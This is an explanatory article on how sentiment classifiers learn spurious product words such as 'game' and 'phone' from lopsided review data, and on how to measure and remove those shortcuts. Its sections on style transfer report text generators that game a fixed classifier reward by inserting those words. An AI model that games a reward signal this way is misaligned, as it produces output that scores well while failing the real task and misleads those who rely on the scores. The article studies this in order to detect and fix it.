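Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the first half of their pipeline to RewardBench 2, a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers. Developers use such data to evaluate reward models, whose scores help train chatbots. In one part of the data, answers of more than 300 words were more likely to be rejected (odds ratio 6.4). In another, answers that named a Harry Potter house were more likely to be preferred (odds ratio 3.6). The house names resemble category words because they identify an answer's topic, not its quality.

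Ravuru and Srivastava found these correlations in the data but did not test a reward model on them. Reber and colleagues tested several reward models with double rewrites, and the results often differed considerably from a plain comparison of average scores. The plain comparison gave much larger effects for length, so some of reward models' reported preference for long answers may come from the evaluation texts.

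### Keeping only the suspect words

The opposite test removes everything except the suspect words. In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) reduced each text to its stop words, such as "and", "of" and "the", and shuffled those words. They balanced the labels, so guessing would be right half the time. BERT fine-tuned only on the shuffled words correctly classified 77.3% of Yelp reviews and 68.7% of IMDB reviews.

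These figures measure how well the stop words predict the label, which is a property of the data. To see what an ordinary classifier had learned, Liusie and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on complete IMDB reviews and then tested it on the shuffled stop words. Its accuracy was 57.7%, compared with 60.0% for a network of the same design without pretraining. The gap was wider for Yelp, where BERT reached 56.6% and the network without pretraining reached 65.0%.

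BERT therefore seems to rely only slightly on stop words, and its earlier training probably helps. But the low scores could also mean that it handles text as strange as a shuffled list poorly. The stop words aren't completely neutral either, because the standard list that Liusie and colleagues used includes "no" and "not", and the number of words left over still indicates the review's length.

The same test would work for category words if the tester looked only at texts that contain the suspect words. Stop words appear in nearly every review, but any given category word is absent from most. Suppose a classifier used only "game" and "phone" in the Amazon training sentences, predicting the sentiment each word appears with more often and guessing when neither appeared. It would be right only about 51% of the time overall, despite the two words' high bias ratios.

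Keeping only a few words of a review can also reveal a shortcut that single edits miss. If a review contains "game", "console" and "controller", replacing any one of them may barely change the prediction because the classifier still associates the other two with the same label. Keeping only those three words would show whether together they are enough to make the classifier predict a complaint.

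## Measuring the accuracy lost when the correlation changes

An edit test can show that a classifier uses "game", but not how many reviews it gets wrong as a result. Measuring that requires test data in which the word no longer predicts the label.

### Crossing each word with each label

The tester groups texts into four cells by label (positive or negative) and by whether they contain the category word. After collecting enough texts for every cell, the tester reports the accuracy in each cell, the lowest of the four, and how far the lowest is below ordinary held-out accuracy.

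The table gives an example with invented accuracies, but its ordinary test set has the same proportions as the Amazon training sentences, assuming no sentence contains "game" twice.

| Cell | Ordinary test set | Crossed test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Game", positive | 1 sentence | 1,000 sentences | 10% |
| "Game", negative | 136 | 1,000 | 99% |
| No "game", positive | 4,999 | 1,000 | 90% |
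| No "game", negative | 4,864 | 1,000 | 90% |

This classifier's accuracy on the ordinary test set is 90.1%, although it misclassifies nine out of ten positive sentences about games. Its accuracy on those sentences, the worst cell, is 80 points lower. The shortcut slightly raises accuracy on the ordinary set because it is right on nearly all of the 136 negative sentences. On the crossed set, accuracy is 72%. A shop would see the same accuracy if half of its reviews contained "game" and opinions were evenly divided.

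Robust accuracy, measured here on the two "game" cells together, is 54.5%. This average can also hide differences between the cells. A classifier with 54% accuracy in one cell and 55% in the other would get the same score, but its accuracy would be near chance in both, whereas this classifier's predictions depend on the word. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks in which the test data differ from the training data, therefore uses worst-group accuracy for some of its tasks. On a set of online comments, ordinary training reached 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% on the worst group.

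The most important cell is usually the hardest to fill, in this case positive sentences containing "game". The word appears only 58 times in positive sentences in the Amazon training data, and moving those sentences to the test set would make the training data even more lopsided. The 4- and 5-star reviews in the video game file of McAuley's original collection are a better source. The other cells should come from the same collection, so that differences in length or style don't affect the comparison.

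The cells also need to be fairly large. When accuracy is near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way with 100 texts and about 3 with 1,000. As with word counts, the most extreme of many results partly reflects luck. Testing 50 words produces 100 cells containing a suspect word. Even if the true accuracy were 90% in every cell and each had 100 texts, the lowest score would typically be about 82%, so the worst-scoring cell should be tested again on new texts.

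Even a reliably low score may mean that the texts in that cell are harder, not that the classifier has learned a shortcut. *WILDS* describes such a case in data on New York police stops, where models predicted whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups, but models trained specifically on the groups with the worst results did no better on them. To check whether the texts are harder, the tester can train a second classifier on data without the correlation and compare the two on the same cells.

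A classifier's confidence can't replace this test. Expected calibration error, a common measure, groups predictions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. A classifier that gave every sentence with "game" a 0.8% chance of being positive would be perfectly calibrated on the Amazon data, where 0.8% of those sentences are positive. *The Reliability Paradox* (Bihani and Rayz, 2025) compared five language models on eight datasets and found that the better-calibrated ones tended to rely more on shortcuts. But the paper also counts opinion words such as "awesome" as shortcuts, so the result is weak evidence about category words in particular.

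### "Book" and "movie" in Amazon reviews

Chew and colleagues made this comparison with the filtered reviews described earlier, in which "book" appears only in positive reviews and "movie" only in negative ones. Before filtering, they had 50,000 training and 50,000 test reviews from a set of 4 million, and they kept a tenth of the training reviews for validation. They trained their reference model on an unfiltered random sample of the same size, so the amount of data can't explain a difference between the two models.

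They tested both models on reviews filtered in the same way and on unfiltered reviews containing at least one of the two words. Each accuracy is an average over three training runs.

| Training reviews | Filtered test reviews | Unfiltered test reviews with "book" or "movie" |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 95.7% | 53.3% |
| Random sample | 94.8% | 95.6% |

The model trained on filtered reviews lost 42.4 points of accuracy when the correlation changed. The other model did well on the same test reviews, so the reviews aren't unusually difficult.

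Chew and colleagues don't report separate accuracies for reviews that agree with the filter and reviews that contradict it. If half of the unfiltered reviews contradicted the filter and the model were right on 95.7% of the rest, its overall accuracy of 53.3% would imply that it was right on only about 11% of the contradicting ones. The model would then be following the word nearly always rather than guessing.

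A similar experiment with online comments had much the same result. A model trained on data in which every comment containing "people" was toxic was 86.5% accurate on filtered test comments, but 50.3% accurate on unfiltered test comments containing "people". A model trained on unfiltered comments was 82.2% accurate on those same unfiltered test comments.

Chew and colleagues deliberately made the bias total, to illustrate the effect clearly and to give their remedies a harder problem. The best remedy raised robust accuracy on the Amazon reviews to 92.9%. Because the bias was total, the 42-point loss shows what can happen when a classifier never sees a counterexample, and is not an estimate of the accuracy lost with an ordinary dataset. They also trained models with weaker biases but did not publish their accuracies.

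### Natural imbalances of whole concepts

Zhou and colleagues measured imbalances already present in review datasets. They looked at whole concepts, such as the style of a shoe, using the labels from ChatGPT and human annotators described earlier.

Their measure, Bias@C, compares accuracy with and without the concept *C*, separately for each label $y$:

$$\Delta_y = \text{Acc}(y, \text{with } C) - \text{Acc}(y, \text{without } C).$$

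With two labels, the bias is the difference between the two results:

$$\text{Bias@C} = \Delta_{\text{pos}} - \Delta_{\text{neg}}.$$

For the invented classifier above, "game" changes accuracy by 10 − 90 = −80 points on positive sentences and by 99 − 90 = 9 points on negative ones. Bias@C is therefore −89, and the minus sign means "game" pushes predictions towards negative. A classifier that is better at recognizing praise than criticism but is unaffected by "game" scores zero, because Bias@C compares accuracy only within each label.

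The shoe reviews have five ratings, from 0 to 4. Bias@C then averages the difference over all ten pairs of ratings, always subtracting the lower rating's $\Delta$ from the higher one's. This simplifies to

$$0.4\,\Delta_4 + 0.2\,\Delta_3 - 0.2\,\Delta_1 - 0.4\,\Delta_0.$$

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 70,117 shoe reviews and tested it on 8,000 others. Bias@C was 11.56 points for "style" and 1.38 for "color". It would be 11.56 if, for example, mentioning style raised accuracy by 9.6 points on each of the two highest ratings and lowered it by 9.6 on each of the two lowest.

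They then repeated the training with artificially biased data. Among the reviews that mentioned each concept, they kept only those with the concept's more common sentiment, so every remaining review that mentioned color was positive and every one that mentioned size was negative. The table shows six of the twelve combinations of dataset and concept. To calculate the accuracies, they balanced the labels of the test reviews that mention the concept.

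| Concept | Bias@C, original data | Bias@C, biased data | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, biased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style (shoes) | 11.56 | 13.74 | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| Color (shoes) | 1.38 | 14.99 | 55.5% | 48.2% |
| Size (shoes) | 2.11 | −3.77 | 55.9% | 47.8% |
| Music (films) | 12.07 | 8.25 | 88.9% | 89.3% |
| Food (Yelp) | 3.42 | 3.93 | 97.1% | 97.6% |
| Food (CEBaB) | −0.71 | 14.94 | 74.1% | 58.1% |

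Across all twelve combinations, the filter lowered average accuracy from 79.4% to 74.3% on reviews that mention the concept, and from 78.1% to 76.6% on those that don't. The average absolute value of Bias@C rose from 3.5 to 8.6 points.

Gains and losses in accuracy can offset each other, as they did in the film reviews. After training on the original data, Bias@C for "music" was 12.07, but accuracy was only 2.6 points lower on reviews that mention music than on those that don't. These figures imply that mentioning music raised accuracy by about 3.4 points on positive reviews and lowered it by about 8.7 on negative ones.

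The smaller values may be due to chance, since the published tables give no margins of error. If each rating had 400 test reviews with the concept and 1,200 without it, and accuracy were 56%, the standard error of Bias@C would be about 1.8 points. The natural values for "color" and "size" would then be indistinguishable from zero. Reviews that mention size are mostly negative, so the value for "size" also has the opposite sign from the one expected. The value for "style" is much too large to be due to chance, but something other than the training data could have caused it.

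### Biased examples in a prompt

Zhou and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning. Each prompt contained eight labeled example reviews, followed by the review to classify. In the biased prompts, the four examples that mentioned the concept had one sentiment and the other four had the opposite one. In the balanced prompts, the examples that mentioned the concept were split evenly between the two sentiments, and so were those that didn't. The researchers repeated each test with three different sets of examples.

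The biased prompts had a smaller effect than biased fine-tuning. For "color", they raised Bias@C from 9.46 to 10.99, whereas fine-tuning had raised it from 1.38 to 14.99. Average accuracy on reviews that mention the concept fell only from 76.8% to 76.4%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a few examples are not enough to establish a strong shortcut. The drop was larger for "food" in the CEBaB reviews, where accuracy fell from 64.4% to 59.9%.

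The balanced prompts also cast doubt on the figure for "style". With them, GPT-3.5, which had not been fine-tuned on the shoe reviews, had a Bias@C of 11.58 for that concept, almost the same as DistilBERT's 11.56. Part of GPT-3.5's bias may come from its earlier training. Or critical reviews that mention style may be harder to rate, perhaps because buyers often praise a shoe's looks before complaining about the fit. In either case, Bias@C includes more than what a classifier learns from an imbalance in its training data. When Zhou and colleagues removed reviews to balance DistilBERT's training data for "style", its score fell only to 9.79.

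### Why the laboratory losses are so much larger

A loss of 42 points for "book" and "movie" can be consistent with losses of a few points from natural imbalances. A spurious word changes a prediction only if it outweighs the rest of the text, and its weight rises steeply as the bias ratio approaches 100%. In naive Bayes with balanced classes, a word with a bias ratio of 80% adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the log odds of its majority label. An opinion word like "great" adds 1.61, so the classifier becomes less confident but still picks the right label. At 90%, the spurious word adds 2.20 and can outweigh one such opinion word. At 99.2%, the ratio for "game", it adds about 4.8 and can outweigh two. If the word never appears with the other label, only the smoothing of the counts limits its weight.

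An experiment with BERT suggests a similar pattern in neural networks, although they don't add up words in this way. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) inserted "honestly" into Yelp reviews. At full strength, the word appeared in every five-star review, no one-star reviews, and intermediate shares of the reviews with ratings in between. At a strength of 0.8, a fifth of the five-star reviews lacked it. They analyzed 100 test reviews with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the words of the text. The word's average contribution to a five-star prediction fell by two-thirds, from 1.58 at full strength to 0.53 at 0.8, after a fairly small change in the data.

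The accuracy loss probably also depends on whether the correlation involves a word or a concept. "Movie" is the same word in every review, whereas reviewers can mention food through hundreds of dishes. That may be one reason why DistilBERT lost no accuracy on Yelp reviews about food, even after training on data in which all such reviews were positive. Another may be that the opinions in those reviews are easy to recognize, as accuracy was already 97%. On the CEBaB reviews, which have five ratings that are harder to tell apart, a correlation with the same concept reduced accuracy by 16 points. The two groups of researchers also used different language models, so their results don't show how much each factor contributes.

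Finally, both groups measured accuracy on texts that contain the word or concept. If 5% of a shop's reviews contained "book" or "movie", a loss of 42 points on those reviews would lower the classifier's overall accuracy by about 2 points. The same classifier could therefore seem almost as accurate as before in that shop but useless in one that sells mainly books and films.

### Earlier tests across product categories

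Long before researchers studied spurious words in this way, Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007) studied how to adapt a sentiment classifier trained on one type of product to another in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*. Their benchmark has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews for each of four product types, including books, DVDs and electronics.

Each product type has equal numbers of both labels, so its name does not help to predict the sentiment. But customers express opinions differently from one type of product to another. "Well-written" is praise for a book and "reliable" is praise for a camera, but a classifier trained only on books may never have seen "reliable". Accuracy can therefore fall between categories either because the classifier has not learned useful words or because it relies on a shortcut that misleads it.

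The main Amazon task in *WILDS* tests models on new reviewers rather than new products. Models trained in the ordinary way predicted star ratings with an average accuracy of 71.9%, but only 53.8% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Accuracy for the reviewers with the worst predictions was similar whether or not the training data included the same people, so unfamiliar reviewers don't explain the gap.

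*WILDS* reports separate experiments that fine-tuned BERT on some product categories and tested it on others. The accuracy losses were mostly modest, and training on four categories worked better than training on one. This is weak evidence against category shortcuts. A model trained on a single category cannot learn that one type of product is better liked than another. A model trained on four could, but its accuracy on a fifth would not reveal this if the fifth had different category words. A test that exposes the shortcut has to keep the words and change the sentiment that goes with them.

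### Tests on newer language models

Zhou, Tang and colleagues measured this loss by adding a sentence such as "I wrote this review in Tokyo" to the start of each Yelp review, naming either a country or a city. In the training data, all one-star reviews named a city, all five-star reviews named a country, and the share naming a country rose gradually in between. The test reviews used different places, so a model could exploit the correlation only by recognizing whether a place was a city or a country. A second test set reversed the correlation.

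A reversed test lowers accuracy more than a balanced test, in which the word doesn't predict the label, because most texts containing the word contradict the shortcut. In the earlier example, accuracy on sentences with "game" would be 54.5% in a balanced test but 10% if every such sentence were positive. Losses from the two kinds of test are therefore not directly comparable.

BERT's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 38.1% when the correlation was reversed. For larger models, Zhou, Tang and colleagues report macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each rating and averages the results. BERT's macro F1 fell from 65.2% to 31.8%, while Llama 3 8B's fell only from 68.9% to 67.1%, which was not statistically significant. However, the added sentence is easy to ignore because it is separate from the opinion. A method that first selects the relevant sentences was also almost unaffected.

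Llama 3 8B did much worse when the shortcut appeared throughout the text. In another version of the data, a language model had rewritten the reviews so that those with high ratings used formal language and those with low ratings used casual language. Reversing that correlation lowered macro F1 from 64.6% to 39.5%. Product vocabulary probably falls between these two cases, since reviewers use it in the same sentences as their opinions but not in every sentence.

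In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested a more extreme correlation using the CEBaB restaurant reviews. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on data in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4 and every other review had a rating of 0 to 2. Each prompt also listed the concepts in the review, which made the shortcut easier to find. On test data with the opposite correlation, the model was much less accurate than one trained without the shortcut, but adding a suitable instruction to the training prompts recovered most of the loss.

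No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested current language models on reviews whose product words conflict with the sentiment. Two studies come close. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026) tests Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on classifying product reviews as positive or negative, but it compares languages, not products. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) uses film reviews and tweets to build classifiers on Qwen models, then applies them to 20,000 Amazon reviews with balanced labels, but it doesn't test product words separately.

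Models that receive only an instruction, without fine-tuning on the lopsided labels, have less opportunity to learn to associate "game" with complaints. They could still have picked up associations between products and opinions from other text, as GPT-3.5 may have done with the style of shoes. A four-cell test with 1,000 reviews per cell would show whether the problem persists without fine-tuning, and would take 4,000 short prompts for each word.

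## Text generators that insert product words to satisfy a classifier

Developers also use sentiment classifiers to train and grade programs that write text, and a classifier's shortcuts can affect what those programs write. The best-documented case is sentiment transfer, in which a generator rewrites a review to express the opposite opinion of the same thing. Li and colleagues give the example of changing "screen is just the right size" to "screen is too small".

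Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2021) say in *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* that a good rewrite has the new style, keeps the content and reads as if a person had written it. A generator could learn to make such rewrites from pairs of reviews that differ only in sentiment, but Shen, Barzilay and Jaakkola point out in *Text Style Transfer with Confounders* that these pairs are very costly or even impossible to collect. Most researchers have only separate sets of positive and negative sentences, so they train a classifier on these and use it to check whether a rewrite has the new sentiment. The classifier is often used both to reward the generator during training and to evaluate the finished system. The system's score is the share of its rewrites that the classifier gives the target label.

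This works poorly on a lopsided dataset, because a good rewrite has the combination of product and opinion that the training data lack. A complaint about a game should become praise for a game, but "game" hardly ever appears in the positive Amazon sentences. The naive Bayes classifier described earlier gave "this game is great" a 4% chance of being positive, so it would reject that rewrite but accept "this kettle is great".

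### Classifier scores and human ratings

Li and colleagues compared seven transfer systems, four of them their own. They paid people to rate 400 rewrites per system and dataset on grammar, content and sentiment, each from 1 to 5, and counted a rewrite as successful if it got at least 4 on all three. They also scored the systems with a classifier they trained on each dataset.

On Yelp, the classifier ranked the systems almost exactly as people did when they rated sentiment (a rank correlation of 0.99), but on Amazon the two rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.04). The table shows four of the systems on Amazon.

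| System | Classifier score | Human rating for sentiment | Successful rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossAligned | 74.1% | 2.9 | 7% |
| RetrieveOnly | 70.3% | 3.1 | 17% |
| DeleteAndRetrieve | 48.0% | 3.4 | 29% |
| DeleteOnly | 45.6% | 3.2 | 24% |

Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the product genres mentioned earlier, whose reviews are mostly positive or mostly negative. For example, their systems write negative reviews of products that have mostly positive reviews in the training data, and the classifier is unreliable on these.

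The outputs fit this explanation. Two neural systems, DeleteOnly and DeleteAndRetrieve, turned the "worst game" into the "best game". CrossAligned, an older neural system, produced "best thing" instead, which loses the content but also removes "game", the word that would count against the output. RetrieveOnly returns a sentence from the target side of the training data, so its product words usually already match the label.

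Other differences between the datasets may have contributed. The systems' average sentiment ratings ranged only from 2.8 to 3.4 on Amazon, compared with 2.1 to 4.2 on Yelp, so small errors could more easily change how the systems ranked. Amazon sentences also seem harder to rewrite. Even the human rewrites that Li and colleagues commissioned succeeded only 44% of the time on Amazon, compared with 75% on Yelp.

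### A generator with four rewards

Liu and colleagues trained a generator directly on such scores. They started from GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it to continue a source sentence and a marker for the target sentiment with a rewrite. In the first stage of training, the generator rewrites a sentence and then tries to recover the original from the rewrite. A classifier already rewards it for reaching the target sentiment. The second stage uses four rewards:

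- **Sentiment:** the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the target label.
- **Content:** the similarity between the source and the rewrite, calculated from the average vectors of their word pieces and adjusted for length.
- **Fluency:** the source's perplexity minus the rewrite's. Perplexity is higher when a language model finds a text harder to predict.
- **Naturalness:** the logarithm of the probability that another network, trained to tell rewrites from real sentences, accepts the rewrite as real.

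Each reward enters the training loss with a minus sign. With the weights that Liu and colleagues chose, the total is

$$L = L_{\text{sentiment}} + 20\,L_{\text{content}} + 2\,L_{\text{fluency}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{naturalness}} + L_{\text{copy}},$$

where the last term teaches the generator to reproduce a sentence when the target sentiment is the one it already has.

Changing one noun can increase the total reward even with a weight of 20 on content similarity. Raising the classifier's probability from 5% to 95% increases the sentiment reward by ln 19, or 2.94. If the other rewards stay the same, the total increases as long as the change lowers the similarity by less than about 0.15.

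The sentiment reward also gives the generator unusually detailed feedback. Liu and colleagues feed the classifier a weighted average of the possible words at each position, so that gradients can pass back to the generator and it can learn which words would raise the score. If the classifier associates "game" with complaints, "game" will be one of those words when the target sentiment is negative.

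The naturalness reward can prevent a trick seen earlier on the Yelp data. Without that reward and the fluency reward, the generator put a strongly emotional word at the start of a sentence and changed little else. Its transfer score fell from 95.2% to 58.4% when Liu and colleagues deleted the first word of every rewrite. The same deletion lowered the score of the final Yelp model, trained with both rewards, only from 94.2% to 88.2%.

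### From jeans to phones

Using Amazon reviews, Liu and colleagues trained one version of the generator with a fixed classifier and another with a classifier they kept updating. The version with the fixed classifier learned to replace nouns with "game" or "phone". It changed a warning not to waste money on "these jeans" into a sentence about not needing to spend money on "these phones". It also changed a sentence about making beef bolognese in the oven to say that the dish had turned out wonderfully "in the game".

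The naturalness reward is less useful here than on Yelp because a sentence about phones, unlike the absurd bolognese sentence, is natural in a product review. The usual measures of quality hardly changed either. The table compares the two versions with rewrites by people. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a rewrite shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Rewrites | Transfer score | Perplexity | BLEU |
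|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, fixed classifier | 83.2% | 228 | 29.0 |
| Generator, updated classifier | 62.2% | 205 | 30.1 |
| People | 43.0% | 209 | 100 (same texts) |

A separate fastText classifier produced these transfer scores. It gave the target label to 21.1% of the unchanged source sentences, so its accuracy on the ordinary test set was 78.9%. It gave the target label to only 43.0% of the human rewrites. Li and colleagues' ratings show that some of those rewrites were unsuccessful, so the classifier was not wrong about all of the remaining 57.0%. Even so, a generator that scores 40 points higher than people while replacing ovens with games is clearly exploiting the classifier.

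Liu and colleagues repeated the scoring with a classifier based on BERT. It gave 70.4% to the version with the fixed classifier, 57.6% to the other version and 51.3% to people, the same order as before. The gap between the first version and people shrank from 40 points to 19, so BERT may be less sensitive to the two words.

The generator's reward came from a convolutional network, not from either of the two classifiers used to evaluate it, but inserting product words worked on all three. A classifier with a different design is therefore not an independent check if it was trained on the same imbalanced sentences.

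### Counting "game" and "phone" in the rewrites

Liu and colleagues also counted the two words in the rewrites of the 1,000 test sentences. The table groups the counts by the source sentence's sentiment, with 500 sentences in each group. B-GST and Tag&Gen are earlier transfer systems.

| Text | "game", negative source | "game", positive source | "phone", negative source | "phone", positive source |
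|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentences | 10 | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| Rewrites by people | 10 | 1 | 6 | 18 |
| B-GST | 0 | 55 | 44 | 13 |
| Tag&Gen | 0 | 69 | 5 | 14 |
| Generator, updated classifier | 0 | 26 | 45 | 19 |
| Generator, fixed classifier | 0 | 291 | 4 | 190 |

With the fixed classifier, the generator wrote "game" 291 times when it turned 500 positive reviews negative. The word appears about 14 times per 500 negative sentences in the training data, so the generator used it about 20 times as often as real negative reviews do.

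The "phone" counts in the last row don't fit this explanation. "Phone" is mostly a positive word in the training data, so the generator should have inserted it when rewriting negative reviews, as it did with the jeans. Instead, the table has 190 uses in rewrites of positive reviews and 4 in rewrites of negative ones.

The columns are labeled only "positive" and "negative", but the labels almost certainly refer to the source. Liu and colleagues describe the 291 uses of "game" as coming from 500 positive reviews, and the counts for people are nearly the same as those for the source sentences. The most likely explanation is that someone swapped the two "phone" numbers in that row. The plural "phones" may also be missing from the counts, but that wouldn't explain the 190. The code repository, *Direct Style Transfer*, has a folder of model outputs. If it includes those of the fixed-classifier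 version, counting the uses of "phone" in them would show whether the numbers were swapped.

B-GST and Tag&Gen inserted "game" too, and both dropped it from every rewrite of the ten negative sentences that contained it. Troiano and colleagues classify Tag&Gen as a system that finds style words by their frequencies, and B-GST as one that uses a style classifier's attention scores. Both methods can wrongly mark "game" as an expression of dislike, as Li and colleagues' deletion rule would. A generator can therefore pick up the bias without being rewarded by a classifier, though none of these systems used "game" nearly as often as the one with the fixed classifier.

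### Why updating the classifier helped

Liu and colleagues update the classifier using the generator's rewrites. For each target label, they train it to accept real sentences with that label and to reject both real sentences with the other label and the generator's rewrites. If the generator puts "game" into most of its negative rewrites, the classifier soon learns to treat the word as a sign that a sentence is a rewrite and should be rejected.

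A simplified classifier that only checks whether a sentence contains "game" makes the effect easy to calculate. Let $p$ be the share of real negative sentences with the word, $o$ the share of real positive ones and $q$ the share of negative rewrites. If all three groups are the same size, the best such classifier accepts a sentence containing "game" as negative with probability

$$f = \frac{p}{p+o+q}.$$

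From the training counts, $p$ is about 2.7% and $o$ about 0.02%. A fixed classifier was not trained on any rewrites, so $q$ drops out of the formula and $f$ is 99%. If the 291 uses of "game" in the 500 negative rewrites are all in different sentences, 58% of the rewrites contain the word. Updating the classifier then lowers $f$ to 4%, and the generator loses most of its reward when it uses the word.

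This doesn't remove the bias, however. The generator stops gaining from "game" only when sentences with and without the word get the same score, which happens at

$$q = 2p - o,$$

or about 5.4%. That is twice the rate in real negative reviews and would produce 27 uses in 500 rewrites. The version with the updated classifier wrote 26. For positive rewrites of negative reviews, the same calculation gives a negative number, so the generator does best by never writing "game". It wrote the word 0 times, while people kept it in all ten reviews.

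The close match is partly luck, since the calculation ignores the other rewards and every other word. It also predicts 27 uses of "phone" in positive rewrites, but the generator wrote 45, even though the word appeared only 6 times in the source sentences. Still, the calculation suggests why some bias remained. The updated classifier penalizes excessive use of a product word, but it still learns from real sentences, and those that mention games are almost always negative.

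### Which rewrites people preferred

For the human evaluation, Liu and colleagues chose 100 examples per dataset and had three people rate each rewrite's sentiment and content from 1 to 3. On the Amazon dataset, they compared the version with the updated classifier to the two earlier systems.

| System | Transfer score from classifier | Human rating, sentiment | Human rating, content |
|---|---|---|---|
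| Tag&Gen | 79.9% | 1.98 | 1.95 |
| Generator, updated classifier | 62.2% | 2.09 | 2.10 |
| B-GST | 60.3% | 2.04 | 1.77 |

The classifier scored Tag&Gen almost 18 points higher than Liu and colleagues' generator, but people rated Tag&Gen lowest for sentiment. The differences in the sentiment ratings are small, and Liu and colleagues report a significant advantage for their generator only on the average of sentiment, content and fluency. The ratings therefore don't prove that Tag&Gen was worse at changing sentiment, but they don't support its large lead on the classifier either.

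The evaluation did not include the version with the fixed classifier. People would presumably have rated its content poorly, but nobody has measured how often they would have agreed that its rewrites had the new sentiment. One rewrite, which was supposed to make a satisfied review negative, is still plainly positive: "This game does the job i need it for!"

No studies from 2025 or 2026 seem to have counted product words in reviews written or rewritten by newer language models. A model that rewrites a review from an instruction alone has not learned to satisfy a classifier trained on the Amazon sentences, so it should have little tendency to turn jeans into phones. Further training on that classifier's scores could create that tendency. Comparing the product words in the source and the rewrite would reveal it without a classifier.

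### Controlling the product separately

A more direct remedy is to tell the generator which product category to write about. *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* (Subramanian, Lample and colleagues, 2018) does this for Amazon reviews in five categories, including books and electronics. It uses complete reviews instead of single sentences, partly because a sentence may not share the sentiment of its review.

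The generator receives the average of two vectors, one for the target sentiment and one for the target category. During training, it rewrites a review to match randomly chosen attributes, then tries to restore the original from the rewrite and the original attributes. This procedure uses no classifier reward, and it exposes the generator to requests for unusual combinations of category and sentiment.

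Adding category control hardly affected sentiment control, which a classifier measured at 82.6% before and 82.5% after. Requests for a new category succeeded 81.4% of the time. However, the main results don't show how often a change of sentiment also changed the category by accident. The classifiers used for evaluation were again trained on the researchers' own datasets, so they could have learned any imbalance in the data.

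Hu and Li (2022), in *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, measured that kind of accident. They treat the product category as a sign of a hidden common cause, $z$, that affects both sentiment and text. An ordinary generator asked for sentiment $a$ learns the distribution of texts $x$ in the training data,

$$p(x \mid a) = \sum_z p(x \mid a,z)\,p(z \mid a).$$

If 90% of the positive training reviews are about restaurants, about 90% of its positive reviews will be too. Hu and Li instead aim for

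$$p(x \mid do(a)) = \sum_z p(x \mid a,z)\,p(z),$$

where $do(a)$ means setting the sentiment without changing anything that influences it. The weights $p(z)$ no longer depend on the sentiment, so if half of all reviews are about restaurants, half of the positive ones should be as well.

To rewrite an existing review, their model infers $z$ from the text, switches the sentiment and generates a new text with the same $z$. As in Liu and colleagues' work, a classifier rewards the model for reaching the new sentiment. Two other training objectives require that the same $z$ can be inferred from the rewrite and, when the original category is known, that the category can be too. A rewrite that changes jeans into phones should violate both requirements.

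Hu and Li tested this on Yelp reviews selected so that 90% of restaurant reviews were positive and 90% of other reviews were negative. They kept the category labels for only 10,000 of the 510,000 training reviews, and 1,000 of these went against the correlation. The next table shows results for reviews generated from scratch. Category bias is the share of outputs that follow the correlation between category and sentiment in the training data, so 50% means no link.

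| Generator | Correct sentiment | Category bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model given the sentiment | 79.1% | 78.7% |
| Causal model without the two further objectives | 91.1% | 89.2% |
| Full causal model | 96.3% | 59.8% |

The model in the middle row uses a reward from a classifier trained on the biased reviews. It controlled sentiment better than the ordinary model but also linked sentiment more strongly to category, much as happened with Liu and colleagues' fixed classifier. The reward may not be the only cause, because the two models also differ in design. The judge is more trustworthy here than in the earlier experiments because Hu and Li trained it on a large unbiased set of reviews. Human raters also found less category bias in the full model's reviews (56%) than in those of an ordinary model given both sentiment and category (73%).

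The benefit was smaller for rewriting. The two additional objectives lowered category bias from 67.8% to 61.4%, while the share of correct sentiments rose from 75.0% to 77.0%. Two older systems kept much more of the original wording, but often because they returned the review unchanged, and they produced the new sentiment less than half the time.

One could also remove the product's contribution from the classifier's score. Xu, He and colleagues (*Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier*, 2022) start with one classifier that uses everything in an example and another that uses only the feature they want to change. They divide the first classifier's probabilities by the second's and rescale the results to get a classifier for everything else. When the labels are balanced, this is the same as subtracting the second classifier's log odds from the first's. In the naive Bayes example,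 "this game is great" scores −3.26 in total, and subtracting the opinion word's 1.61 leaves −4.87 for "game".

Xu and colleagues use the remaining classifier to correct a generator's reward, so that changing the other features does not increase it. When the task was to change the color of a digit in an image, the best version of their method always preserved the background color, while an ordinary system did so in 14.3% of cases. On photographs of faces, the share that kept the second feature rose from 16.8% to 57.4%.

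Applying the method to reviews would require a classifier that responds to opinions and ignores product words. Ordinary training on the Amazon sentences doesn't produce one, so the developer would first have to fix the data or the training.

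## Changing the dataset to remove the correlation

Once dataset builders decide that a word is spurious, they can remove its correlation with the label before training. They can mask the word, delete examples, reweight them, collect more, or write new versions of existing reviews with the opposite sentiment, listed here roughly from least to most effort. The table shows what three of these options would involve for the Amazon training sentences, counting each occurrence of a word as one sentence.

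| | "game" | "phone" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative sentences | 58 and 7,548 | 8,947 and 2,742 |
| Deletion: sentences to discard | 7,490 negative (98.5%) | 6,205 positive (53.1%) |
| Reweighting: weight of each sentence with the rarer label | 130 | 3.3 |
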